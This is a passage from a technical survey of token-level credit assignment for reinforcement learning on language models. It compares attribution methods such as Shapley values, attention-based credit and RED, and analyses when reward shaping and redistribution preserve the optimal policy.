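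A model with one feature shows why. If its output is 1 for the real input and 0 for the baseline, completeness forces the attribution to be 1, whether the output is rising, flat or falling at the real input. The proof generalizes this by constructing, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, a model that has both. In experiments on networks trained with real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

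Completeness is attractive for credit assignment because it makes the shares add up to a fixed total. Those shares are still meaningful under the theorem, since with one token and one blank, a complete attribution is exactly the removal effect. But the theorem limits what we can infer from them about alternatives. They may show that "Canberra" scores better than a blank, but the model also has to learn whether it scores better than "Sydney".

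The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues show are reliable for sufficiently small changes, but changing a word is rarely a small enough change. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which here means removal or replacement tests. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for the internal components of language models. Interventions measure causal effects but need a separate run for each component, while gradients cover all components at once but can miss important ones.

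### Comparing both with a counterfactual test

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) directly compared a replacement test with a gradient method. Like Khandoga and colleagues, they measured effects on the language model's own final answer.

The replacement version, OAR-P, replaces each token of the reasoning with a padding token and measures how far the model's probabilities for the answer move. It uses the KL divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and positive otherwise. The gradient version, OAR-G, adds a little random noise to all the embeddings, calculates the same divergence and takes its gradient for each token. It then multiplies this gradient by the token's embedding and drops the sign. Without the noise, the divergence would be at its minimum of zero, so its gradient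 would be zero too. A token's score therefore depends partly on the random noise drawn.

Li, Kang and colleagues tested the two versions against what they call an oracle. They took correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one token with the model's second choice and let the model rewrite the rest. If the new answer was wrong, they labelled the token a causal pivot. They then ranked the tokens of 500 solutions by each method and counted how many pivots were among the highest-ranked. OAR-P found the most at every cut-off. OAR-G came second, and both found substantially more than ranking by the model's uncertainty at each token.

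This result favours replacement tests. The oracle has the model rewrite everything after the replaced token, so it comes closer than OAR-P to $q(s,a)$, the average reward after choosing a token. A replacement test on fixed text evidently carries some information about $q(s,a)$.

However, the oracle starts from correct solutions and tries one alternative per token, so it can't identify tokens whose replacement would have repaired a wrong answer. It also tests only how a method ranks tokens, and a method can rank them well while assigning credit in the wrong proportions. Since the KL divergence is never negative, neither version shows whether a token helped or hurt.

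Models trained with the gradient version averaged 53.2% on mathematics benchmarks, close to the 53.7% for OAR-P, and training took 1.4 times as long as with GRPO, compared with 4.2 times for OAR-P. Measuring the outcome by the full probabilities over the answer's tokens found more pivots than using only the probability of the model's answer, perhaps because a single probability misses shifts among the alternatives.

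### Averaging over many removals

Removing one piece at a time gives misleading results when pieces overlap. If a response states the correct answer twice, deleting either statement may leave the score unchanged, and both appear worthless. Shapley values deal with this by removing pieces in many combinations. In SCAR, Cao and Zhang divide a response into $N$ units and give unit $i$ the share

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

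where $P$ is the set of all units and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the units in $S$ are present. The bracket is the amount that unit $i$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. If the answer appears twice and either statement alone earns 1 point, each statement receives 0.5.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with the response "I like apples". It assigns invented scores to all eight combinations of present and masked words, and the full response scores 2.1. The Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples", which add up to 2.1 apart from rounding.

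Unlike attention weights, Shapley values can be negative. Cao and Zhang give the example of a film review that says some scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". "Moving" received +4.0 and "disturbing" −0.5, but "sit" received −1.8. Such shares can be hard to reconcile with a reader's judgement, but that doesn't make them unfaithful, because the words may really have affected the reward model's score that way.

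The number of combinations doubles with each additional unit. For longer responses, Cao and Zhang therefore use phrases or sentences as units and replace Shapley values with Owen values. To calculate these, they arrange the units in groups and, for each unit, treat every other group as a block, so the number of runs grows with the square of $N$. Owen values are not in general equal to Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues, who also use them, state that they give the same result. Suppose the score is 1 when three words are all present and otherwise 0, and two of the words form a group. The Shapley values are a third each, while the Owen values are a quarter for each grouped word and a half for the other.

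Besides taking less compute, scores for larger units can represent functions that scores for single features can't. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves this even for some very simple functions when features are correlated. For example, "not bad" has its effect as a phrase, so any division of credit between the two words is somewhat arbitrary. The drawback is that a phrase or sentence gets a single share of the credit for everything in it.

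### Scores for text with holes

Cao and Zhang replace missing pieces with empty spaces, and Koo and colleagues use a mask marker. Neither resulting text resembles the finished responses a reward model is trained on, so the score for "I [blank] apples" may reflect the missing verb, the strange formatting or nothing meaningful.

Shapley values depend heavily on such text. The formula gives every size of $S$ the same total weight. With ten sentences, only a tenth of a sentence's share comes from removing it from the complete response. Another tenth comes from adding it to an empty one, and about half comes from comparisons in which most of the other sentences are missing. Averaging over combinations handles overlap better than a single removal, but it relies on less natural text.

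Cao and Zhang also set the score of an empty response to 0, even if the reward model would give it a different score $c$. This changes the share of each of the $N$ units by $c/N$, regardless of its content. If $c = -5$ and the response has ten sentences, each sentence's share falls by 0.5. The adjustment makes the shares add up to the full reward, but it can turn a small positive contribution into a negative one.

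Cao and Zhang acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score partial text meaningfully. They describe a better definition of $v(S)$, which keeps the units in $S$, has the language model fill the gaps many times, and averages the scores of the completed responses. This would avoid unnatural text but require far more computation. It would also measure something different, because the result would depend on what the language model tends to write as well as on the reward model.

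### How a softmax hides negative contributions

Koo and colleagues estimate token contributions with SHAP and with LIME, which scores many masked copies of a response and fits a linear formula to the results. Both methods can report that a token lowered the score. But before dividing the reward, Koo and colleagues pass the contributions through a softmax, the same function that produces attention weights:

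$$w_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

The $w_i$ are all positive and add up to 1. Token $i$ receives $w_i$ times the reward, combined with other terms, and an automatic search chooses how much weight each term gets. Suppose three parts of a response contribute +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6, for a total reward of 0.6. Their softmax shares are 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, so they receive 0.36, 0.16 and 0.07, which means the part that lowered the reward by 0.6 still receives a small positive amount.

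The formula reverses the order of credit whenever the total reward is negative, however accurate the contributions are. If the third part contributes −1.8 instead, the reward is −0.6 and the shares are 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04. The best part of the response then receives −0.40, while the only part that lowered the reward receives −0.02. Centring the scores helps with the sign problem in Attention Based Credit, but here it would make reversals more common because more rewards would be negative.

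In long responses, the softmax also flattens the differences between tokens. If the contributions of 200 tokens all lie between −0.05 and +0.05, the largest share is at most 1.11 times the smallest. This nearly uniform credit protects training from errors in the contributions but discards most of the information from SHAP or LIME. Dividing the contributions by their sum would preserve their signs and proportions, but is unstable when the sum is close to zero. Shapley values don't have to be converted, because SCAR can use them directly as rewards.

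### Scoring a response as it grows

RED avoids blanks by scoring the response after each token. Li and colleagues give token $y_t$ the share

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including that token. RED applies the reward model's scoring layer at every position instead of only the last, so one run is enough. When the shares are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving $R(x,y)$ minus the score of the prompt with no response. That missing amount is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response earns more.

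In principle, this could be a better basis for training than a removal test. Suppose the partial score equalled the average final reward over all the ways the language model might continue. The token's share would then be $q(s,a)$ minus the average reward expected before the model chose the token, which is the token's advantage and the most useful credit it could have.

Training on finished responses does not target such partial scores, so the scores at earlier positions are by-products. An unfinished sentence may score badly just because it is unfinished, as these invented scores for the Canberra response illustrate. The prompt alone scores 0.3.

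| Part just added | Score so far | RED share | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| "The capital is" | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| "Canberra" | 0.6 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| Full stop | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

The shares add up to 0.7, the final score minus the prompt's 0.3. "Canberra" gets the most credit, as it should. But "The capital is" gets a large penalty for leaving the sentence incomplete, and the full stop gets 0.4 for completing it, even though deleting the full stop from the finished response would not change the score.

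Li and colleagues tested how accurate RED's shares need to be by adding random noise to them and adjusting the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the natural variation among a response's token rewards, RED still beat training with the whole reward at the end of the response. The noise was unrelated to the text, so the test does not cover a reward model that consistently favours tokens that finish a sentence.

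## Do attribution errors follow surface features of the text?

The noise in the RED experiment was unrelated to the text, but real attribution errors might depend on it. For example, an attention-based method could give full stops too much credit in every response. A fairly small experiment would show whether a given method does this with a given reward model, because the reward model supplies both the attributions and the removal effects.

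### A regression that would settle the question

The experimenter would take a few hundred responses and record two numbers for each token $t$: the reward $\hat r_t$ that the method gives it, and its removal effect $\Delta_t$. The token's error is $e_t = \hat r_t - \Delta_t$. A regression then estimates how well surface features predict the error:

$$e_t = \alpha + \gamma\,\Delta_t + \beta_1 x_{1t} + \dots + \beta_5 x_{5t} + \varepsilon_t$$

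The five features $x$ are whether the token is punctuation, its position in the response, how common it is, its length in characters, and its log probability under the language model. The constant $\alpha$ can differ between responses, and $\varepsilon_t$ is what the formula does not predict. Large values of $\beta$ would mean that the errors follow surface features.

The removal effect $\Delta_t$ has to appear on the right-hand side of the formula as well. Full stops usually contribute little, so any method that evens out the credit will give them too much, whether or not it responds to punctuation. Uniform credit is the extreme case, with $\gamma = -1$ and every $\beta$ equal to zero. With $\Delta_t$ included, each $\beta$ compares tokens that contributed equally.

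Suppose responses have 100 tokens and earn a reward of 1. Suppose also that, among tokens whose removal lowers the score by about 0.002, an attention-based method gives full stops an average credit of 0.030 and other tokens 0.006. The coefficient for punctuation is then the difference, 0.024. In a response with eight full stops, about 0.19 of the reward goes to them just because they are full stops.

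This test would take about 40,000 runs of the reward model for 200 responses of 200 tokens each, fewer than the roughly 64,000 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to fit AT2. Nobody appears to have published it for attributions used in training, and neither Chan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran it.

The removal effects could themselves depend on surface features, because deleting a full stop leaves a kind of text the reward model has rarely scored. Repeating the measurement by replacing tokens instead of deleting them, for example with a padding token, would show which coefficients stay similar.

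Noise in the removal effects can also make a perfectly accurate attribution look biased towards content words. Content words usually matter more than punctuation, and a regression can't fully adjust for this if its measure of how much each token mattered is noisy. Some of the difference will show up in the coefficient for punctuation. This is a risk mainly when the replacement is random or when the language model rewrites the rest of the response.

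### Why attention collects on a few tokens

The best-understood reason to expect surface-related errors is the attention sink, a token that takes up the weight a head must place somewhere even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head detects a feature that a 100-token text does not contain. If every token matches the query equally badly, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head adds a meaningless average of all the value vectors. If one token's match score $q\cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ is 6 higher than the others', that token gets a weight of 0.80. If its value vector is also close to zero, its large weight reduces what the head adds to the result to about a fifth.

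*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) credits Xiao and colleagues (2023) with discovering that the first token in large language models gets disproportionate attention, regardless of its meaning. In a network that reads from left to right, the first token is a convenient sink for attention because every later position can attend to it.

Attention Based Credit avoids part of this problem because it drops the prompt's weights, including the weight on the first token. But it then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, which magnifies them. If the first token has a weight of 0.80 and the rest of the prompt has 0.15, the response's weights total 0.05. The method multiplies each of them by 20, so a comma with a stray weight of 0.01 receives a fifth of the reward.

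Sinks can also occur later in a text. Mutisya and Mugane studied NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. As it writes a translation, it attends to the tokens of the source sentence. They ran 1,000 English sentences through it for each of four African languages and added up the attention that each type of source token received:

| Translation into | Special markers (%) | Language tags (%) | Punctuation (%) | All other tokens (%) |
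|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| Kikuyu | 86.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Luo | 85.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

Almost all of the attention to special markers went to the end-of-sentence marker. Results were similar for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, where ordinary tokens received 17% to 20%.

Mutisya and Mugane argue that these sinks depend on vocabulary rather than position, unlike the first-token sink in a language model, because the model gives the surplus to particular tokens that occur in every sentence. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because the end marker is always the same token in the same place, and they also suggest that its position at the end makes it a natural boundary. Moving the marker, or putting another token at the end, would be a better test. The paper is also inconsistent about language tags,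 whose share is 40% to 45% in its discussion but at most 2% in the measurements above.

Sentences contain little punctuation, so even a small share of the attention can be large per mark. The source sentences averaged 22.4 tokens, and if a typical one had two punctuation marks, each mark got roughly two to three times as much attention as an ordinary token. That fits the large weights on punctuation in BERT, where the vectors multiplied by those weights tended to be short.

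If a reward model's last layer behaved like NLLB-200, most of the response's attention would go to the end-of-text token. This attribution error would be large but fairly harmless, because ordinary training already assigns the whole reward to that token. Extra attention on commas and full stops in the middle of a response would be more concerning.

### When punctuation carries information

Heavy attention to punctuation may serve a purpose. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined the attention of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school arithmetic problems. Commas, full stops and line breaks consistently received more attention in several layers and heads. They hypothesize that these tokens mark natural boundaries, where the model gathers information from the preceding tokens and passes on a summary. They base this on plots of attention in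 individual responses and did not test it by removing the punctuation.

They did test whether attention in general indicates influence. For each token, they averaged the attention it received from the rest of the response, using only the heads that attend furthest back. In 70 problems, they then forced the model to write one of its most likely candidate tokens at either a heavily or a lightly attended position, and let it continue. The new and old continuations shared fewer content words after changes at heavily attended positions (mean overlap 0.534) than after changes at lightly attended ones (0.631). Changing the heavily attended position had the bigger effect in 87% of trials.

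In one example, the model begins by restating a question about how much someone spends on yogurt over 30 days. Changing "much" to "long" in the restatement led the model to solve a different problem and give a wrong answer, while changing "over" to "in" left the rest of the response unchanged.

So attention from later tokens carries some information about a token's influence, even if the average difference is modest. But Li and colleagues don't break the result down by type of token, so we can't tell whether changing a heavily attended full stop has much effect. They also measured a language model's attention and the text it goes on to write, and a reward model's last layer could behave differently.

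Suppose the summary hypothesis is right and a reward model gets the content of each sentence from the position of its full stop. A large weight there correctly describes where the information is, but credit is meant to make the token at that position more or less likely. If the reward model could form the same summary at the next token, deleting the full stop would hardly change the score, so almost all the credit should go to the words of the sentence. But if deleting the full stop prevented the summary and lowered the score, the full stop would have a real effect, and a faithful attribution should report it.

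Attention that favours punctuation is an attribution error only where it gives a mark more weight than the effect of removing that mark justifies. Deleting the decimal point from "3.5", for example, turns a right answer into a wrong one. A regression that treats all punctuation alike might miss the difference between that decimal point and the full stop at the end of the sentence.

### Likelihood and uncertainty

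The closest published work to the proposed test is *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026), which audited credit for a language model agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It examined credit for whole turns instead of tokens. One of the credit scores it audited was "implicit credit", which depends on the probability the model assigns to an action when given the episode's outcome. To measure what a turn contributed, Zhang restored the simulation to that point, executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, let the agent continue and compared the success rates.

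Implicit credit showed no detectable relation to these measured effects. The median rank correlation within an episode was 0.019 (95% interval −0.109 to 0.081). Scores from a larger model acting as a judge correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.114 (interval 0.027 to 0.168).

Implicit credit did often agree with a much simpler signal, the average log-probability of the agent's action. In 30 failed episodes, Zhang used each score to choose one of four turns at which to try a different action. The turn with the lowest implicit credit also had the lowest average log-probability in 23 episodes, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The regression would show a systematic error in a credit score that closely follows likelihood but not the measured effect.

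However, the audit doesn't establish that attribution errors follow surface features. The measured effects come from a limited number of random replays, and their noise could hide a real relationship. With more replays, the median correlation for implicit credit was 0.200, but the interval ran from −0.316 to 0.600. Implicit credit is also computed from a likelihood, so some agreement with likelihood is inevitable. And an unlikely action may well be the one that ruined the episode, in which case a score that picks it out is correct.

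*TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence at the level of tokens. It adjusts each token's GRPO credit using two quantities, deviation and entropy. Deviation measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and is low when one token has nearly all the probability. In successful responses, TIDE gives the most credit to tokens where both are high.

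Zhang and colleagues included entropy because deviation alone would also reward confident mistakes. To check this, they took 500 correct solutions to mathematics problems, selected the 20% of tokens with the highest deviation and split them at the median entropy. In the low-entropy group, where the model was confident, 67% of the tokens were erroneous, compared with 23% in the high-entropy group.

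In one of the correct solutions, the model stated that 37 is divisible by 4, with a deviation of 0.77 and an entropy of only 0.03. In another, it made a useful substitution into an equation, with a deviation of 0.81 and an entropy of 0.62. A method that used only deviation would give these two steps similar credit.

The 67% and 23% are error rates for what the model wrote, so they don't directly measure attribution errors. But if the erroneous tokens contributed nothing to the correct answer, credit based on deviation alone would give too much credit to most of the confident departures and to a smaller share of the uncertain ones, so its errors would vary with entropy.

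The exact figures may be unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues don't define "erroneous" and their group sizes don't add up. A fifth of the 412,000 tokens in their sample is about 82,000, so each half of that fifth should contain about 41,000, but they report 9,600. They may have labelled only some of the tokens.

They also compared how well several signals find pivotal tokens, which they labeled using a judge model and a test of whether changing or masking a token flipped the final answer. About 15% of all tokens were pivotal, compared with 40% of the top tenth ranked by attention, 55% of the top tenth ranked by deviation, and 72% of the top tenth ranked by deviation combined with entropy. Attention again did better than chance, but 60% of the tokens it ranked highest were not pivotal. We can't tell from these figures whether those tokens shared a surface feature, such as being punctuation.

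### Word type

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, report how credit varies with the type of token. CAST is a method for distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's probabilities for text that the student has written. It divides the text into short chunks and splits each chunk's credit among its tokens. A token gets more credit if the student was uncertain about it, and less if the teacher's scores change abruptly around it. For one response of 171 chunks, the credit compared with a uniform share was as follows:

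| Type of token | Credit relative to a uniform share |
|---|---|
| Spaces | 1.58 |
| Content words | 1.53 |
| Punctuation | 0.79 |
| Continuations of a word | 0.54 |
| Digits and operators | 0.30 |

Word type clearly predicts this credit, but Yang and colleagues did not measure what each token contributed, so the table can't show whether the credit is wrong. The digits are the hardest to judge. In the expression $2^6$, the digit and operator tokens got practically no credit because the student was almost certain of them. Judged by removal effects, this is probably a large error, since changing the 6 would change the result. But the student already writes the 6 with near certainty, so it has little to gain from more credit there.

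A single response is weak evidence about the exact ratios, but the main cause is clear. After a model begins a word or a calculation, the next token is often obvious, so any credit based on uncertainty tends to favour tokens that begin a new word or idea.

The table also shows that token-level credit doesn't always favour punctuation. CAST gives punctuation less than a uniform share, whereas results from BERT and NLLB-200 suggest that attention gives it more. If attribution errors follow surface features, their direction probably depends on the signal used for attribution, so a result for attention may not hold for entropy or gradients.

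There is even less evidence that attribution errors follow word frequency or word length. The BERT results suggest that attention-based methods give common words too much credit, but nobody appears to have confirmed this in a reward model.

### Surface cues in the reward model itself

Credit can follow surface features even when the attribution is accurate, because the reward model may rely on those features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show how strongly this can depend on the way a reward model computes its score. An explicit reward model, the kind described so far, computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities of a language model trained on the same preferences:

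$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this score splits into a share for each token without a separate attribution method.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases of those responses perfectly, but the implicit models chose correctly only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrased disagreement.

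Competition between tokens explains how this can happen. Suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" at the start of a response from 0.4 to 0.8, which lowers the probability of "Certainly" from 0.3 to 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, "Yes" now has a reward of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while "Certainly" has a reward of $\ln \tfrac{1}{3}$, or −1.10, even though both express agreement. Razin and colleagues derive the general result that training on a preferred response can lower the reward of another response with a similar meaning if the two have few tokens in common.

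The difference was smaller with more realistic data. The explicit models also lost accuracy on general chat responses that had been paraphrased or translated, but they were more robust than the implicit ones. The implicit models' weakness is specific to changes in wording, since they did as well as the explicit models or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code.

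These experiments scored whole responses and did not measure token-level credit, but they suggest caution in interpreting patterns in that credit. If "Yes" consistently receives more credit than "Certainly", the attribution may be wrong, or it may accurately reflect a reward model that scores the word "Yes" higher. The regression separates these explanations because it takes its removal effects from the same reward model. A real difference in how the model scores the two words appears in $\Delta_t$, and only credit beyond what $\Delta_t$ explains counts as an attribution error.

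## When does a wrong attribution change what the model learns?

An attribution error changes what the model learns only if it depends on which token the model chose. Uniform credit, for example, gives full stops too much credit, but its errors cancel out. Finding that another method also gives them too much wouldn't by itself show that training goes wrong.

### Advantage plus error

The ideal credit for a token is its advantage, $A(s,a) = q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the average reward the model earns when it continues from the text $s$. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on estimating this quantity, notes that a response's advantages add up to its reward minus the average reward for the prompt. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the advantages add up to 0.4 in each correct solution and −0.6 in each wrong one.

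We can write any token's credit as its advantage plus an error, $c_t = A(s_t,a_t) + e_t$. (The regression in the previous section compared credit with removal effects. Here the standard is the advantage, because that is what training needs.) Let $\bar e(s,a)$ be the average error when the model chooses token $a$ after the text $s$, taken over all the ways the response might continue. The expected update at that point is

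$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bigl[A(s,a) + \bar e(s,a)\bigr]$$

If $\bar e(s,a)$ is the same for every token, it cancels out as a baseline does, and the error adds only noise. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) states this as a lemma for language models.

If $\bar e(s,a)$ differs between tokens, the model is updated as if choosing $a$ added $\bar e(s,a)$ to the reward. Suppose "So" leads to an average reward of 0.60 and "Thus" to 0.55. An average error of 0.02 in favour of "Thus" makes the model learn to prefer "So" more slowly, and an error of 0.08 makes it learn to prefer "Thus" instead. When the two words lead to the same reward, any systematic error, however small, determines which one the model learns to prefer. Misplaced credit is therefore more likely to change choices of style than choices that determine whether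 an answer is right.

Uniform credit shows how large a harmless error can be. With a baseline $b$, its credit is

$$R - b = A(s,a) + \bigl[R - q(s,a)\bigr] + \bigl[V(s) - b\bigr]$$

The first bracket is luck in the rest of the response, which averages zero. The second is the same whichever token the model chooses. In a correct 1,000-token solution to the problem above, every token gets a credit of 0.4, although all its tokens' advantages add up to only 0.4. Nearly every token gets far too much credit, but the expected update is still right.

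By the same reasoning, a surface feature can matter only where the candidates for a token position differ in it. A fixed bonus for the tenth token of every response has no effect, because every candidate for that position would receive it, but a fixed bonus for full stops matters wherever the model could either end the sentence or continue it.

### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

Chan and colleagues rely on a 1999 theorem about extra rewards to claim that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that earned a reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach without ever reaching the goal.

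Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the learner for each change:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and equals 1 if there is no discounting. Riding away from the goal now loses as much reward as riding back gains. Without discounting, the extra rewards from $s$ to the end add up to $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(s)$, because the potentials in between cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the learner does next, so every action's value changes by the same amount and the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward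 may change the best policy, unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment.

In the error decomposition, $-\Phi(s)$ is an error that doesn't depend on the chosen token. This requires $\Phi(s)$ to be a single number fixed by the text so far.

### The potential in Attention Based Credit

Chan and colleagues' potential is the final reward multiplied by the total attention share of the tokens written so far. Each new token raises the potential by its own share of the reward, which is exactly the reward the method gives that token. But the final reward is the score of the finished response, and the shares come from the reward model's attention after it has processed the whole response. Both depend on tokens the language model hasn't written yet, so the potential of an unfinished text depends on how it is finished.

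Their paper defines the final reward by letting the language model complete the current text. If the model always picks its most probable token, there is only one completion. However, comparing two candidates for the next token means comparing two completions, which can have different rewards and shares. They suggest averaging over completions when the model samples its tokens at random. This average is a proper potential, but its changes are no longer the rewards that the method gives.

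A simple identity shows what goes wrong. In any return-preserving redistribution, a token's reward-to-go is

$$G_t = R - P_t$$

where $P_t$ is the total paid to the tokens before it. $P_t$ occupies the place of a baseline, and it is a legitimate one if the text so far determines it. If the method calculates $P_t$ from the finished response, it can change with the token chosen at step $t$, and the average error then depends on that token.

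Past rewards are usually left out of an action's credit because an action can affect only what comes after it, as Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) explain in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. When credit is divided using attention shares from the finished response, a later token can change the credit earlier tokens get. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues also prove that a baseline may use information from the future if that information is independent of the action given the situation. For example, a footballer's baseline can include how good an unfamiliar teammate turned out to be, because the footballer's own play didn't cause it. Attention shares don't meet this condition if the choice of token changes them.

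### A two-token example

The following example is a derivation with invented numbers. A response has two tokens. The first is already written, and the model chooses $a$ or $b$ as the second.

| Last token | Final reward | Share of first token | Share of last token | Paid to first token | Paid to last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

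Token $a$ leads to the better response, but its reward-to-go is 0.30, compared with 0.72 for $b$. If the model chooses each token half the time, the true advantages of $a$ and $b$ are +0.05 and −0.05. Subtracting the average reward-to-go of 0.51 instead gives them credits of −0.21 and +0.21. Training therefore shifts the model towards $b$, and the average reward falls from 0.95 towards 0.90.

In a sense, the theorem's conclusion still holds in this example. The shares add up to the final reward, so always choosing $a$ earns the highest total under both the original and the redistributed rewards. But the proof only concerns which policy is best, and an algorithm that credits each token with its reward-to-go doesn't move towards that policy.

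Mixing in some of the ordinary end-of-response reward reduces the error. With mixing weight $\beta$, the last token's reward is $1 - 0.7\beta$ for $a$ and $0.9 - 0.18\beta$ for $b$. Token $b$ gets the higher reward when $0.52\beta$ exceeds 0.1, or when $\beta$ is above about 0.19.

Crediting both tokens with the full return, including what the first has already received, removes the effect. The last token would get 1.0 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$. But this is uniform credit, because every token in a response would get the same number.

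When the reward is positive, a token gains if the finished response draws attention away from the earlier text, but a negative reward reverses this incentive, so the token gains if the blame falls on the earlier text. With the same shares as in the table, but rewards of −1.0 for $a$ and −0.9 for $b$, $a$ is now the worse token. Training still favors it because its reward-to-go is −0.30, compared with −0.72 for $b$.

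Exactly equal shares can cause the same problem. Suppose the model has written 100 tokens and can either finish in 10 more, for a reward of 1.0, or ramble for another 100, for a reward of 0.2. If every token gets an equal share of the reward, the reward-to-go is 10/110, or 0.09, for finishing and half of 0.2, or 0.10, for rambling. Rambling has the higher reward-to-go because the tokens still to come make up a larger share of the response.

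How often such reversals happen depends on how much later tokens shift the shares of earlier ones. Some shifting is inevitable because the shares must add up to 1 and the attention weights come from the final position, whose query changes with the last token. But Chan and colleagues report strong results even with $\beta = 1$, so the effect doesn't generally ruin training. One could measure the effect by sampling several continuations of the same text and checking whether the reward assigned to that text varies with the next token.

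### Published conditions for rewards that look ahead

Forbes and colleagues studied a closely related problem. Their subject was intrinsic motivation, meaning extra rewards for behaviour such as exploring. These rewards often depend on much more than the current situation. They proved that potential-based rewards leave the set of best policies unchanged if the expected value of

$$\gamma^{N-t}\,\Phi_N - \Phi_t$$

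doesn't depend on the action at step $t$, where $N$ is the final step and the potentials may depend on anything at all. Attention Based Credit with mixing weight $\beta$ corresponds to $\Phi_N = 0$ and $\Phi_t = \beta P_t$. To meet the condition, the average reward paid to earlier text must not depend on the next token. In the example, that payment is $0.70\beta$ if the model chooses $a$ and $0.18\beta$ if it chooses $b$.

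They also proposed making extra rewards safe by giving each one as it arises and subtracting their total at the last step. Attention Based Credit has the same structure, since it gives out $\beta r$ in shares along the way and subtracts $\beta r$ from the reward at the end. But their proof assumes that each extra reward is "future-agnostic", meaning that later actions don't affect it. Attention Based Credit doesn't meet this assumption because it calculates the shares from the finished response.

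An earlier scheme, whose potentials depended on the learner's actions, had a similar flaw. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the scheme kept an episode's first action optimal but not necessarily the later ones. Likewise, in the two-token example, the first token's reward-to-go is the full reward, and only the later choice is wrong.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of reward shaping, treats redistribution as a related but separate method that needs its own proof because shaping's guarantees don't carry over to it. The review cites Chan and colleagues' paper as having such a proof, so it doesn't make the objection above. It does warn that the shaping argument fails if one potential is recomputed from information that was unavailable at the time while the potential paired with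 it keeps its old value.

A correction is possible in principle. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Bahrpeyma, 2025) lets the extra rewards depend on actions and adjusts them during training so that an action that is worse under the original reward stays worse. The adjustment uses estimates of how much original reward each action leads to. A developer who had accurate estimates of this kind for a language model could use them directly as credit.

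### SCAR and RED

Cao and Zhang state that SCAR also preserves the best policy. Their proof starts from potential-based shaping but never constructs a potential. Instead, it shows that the Shapley values in any response add up to that response's reward, so every policy has the same expected total under both sets of rewards. This is correct, but Attention Based Credit has the same property, and the property doesn't prevent a reversal when the algorithm uses the reward-to-go.

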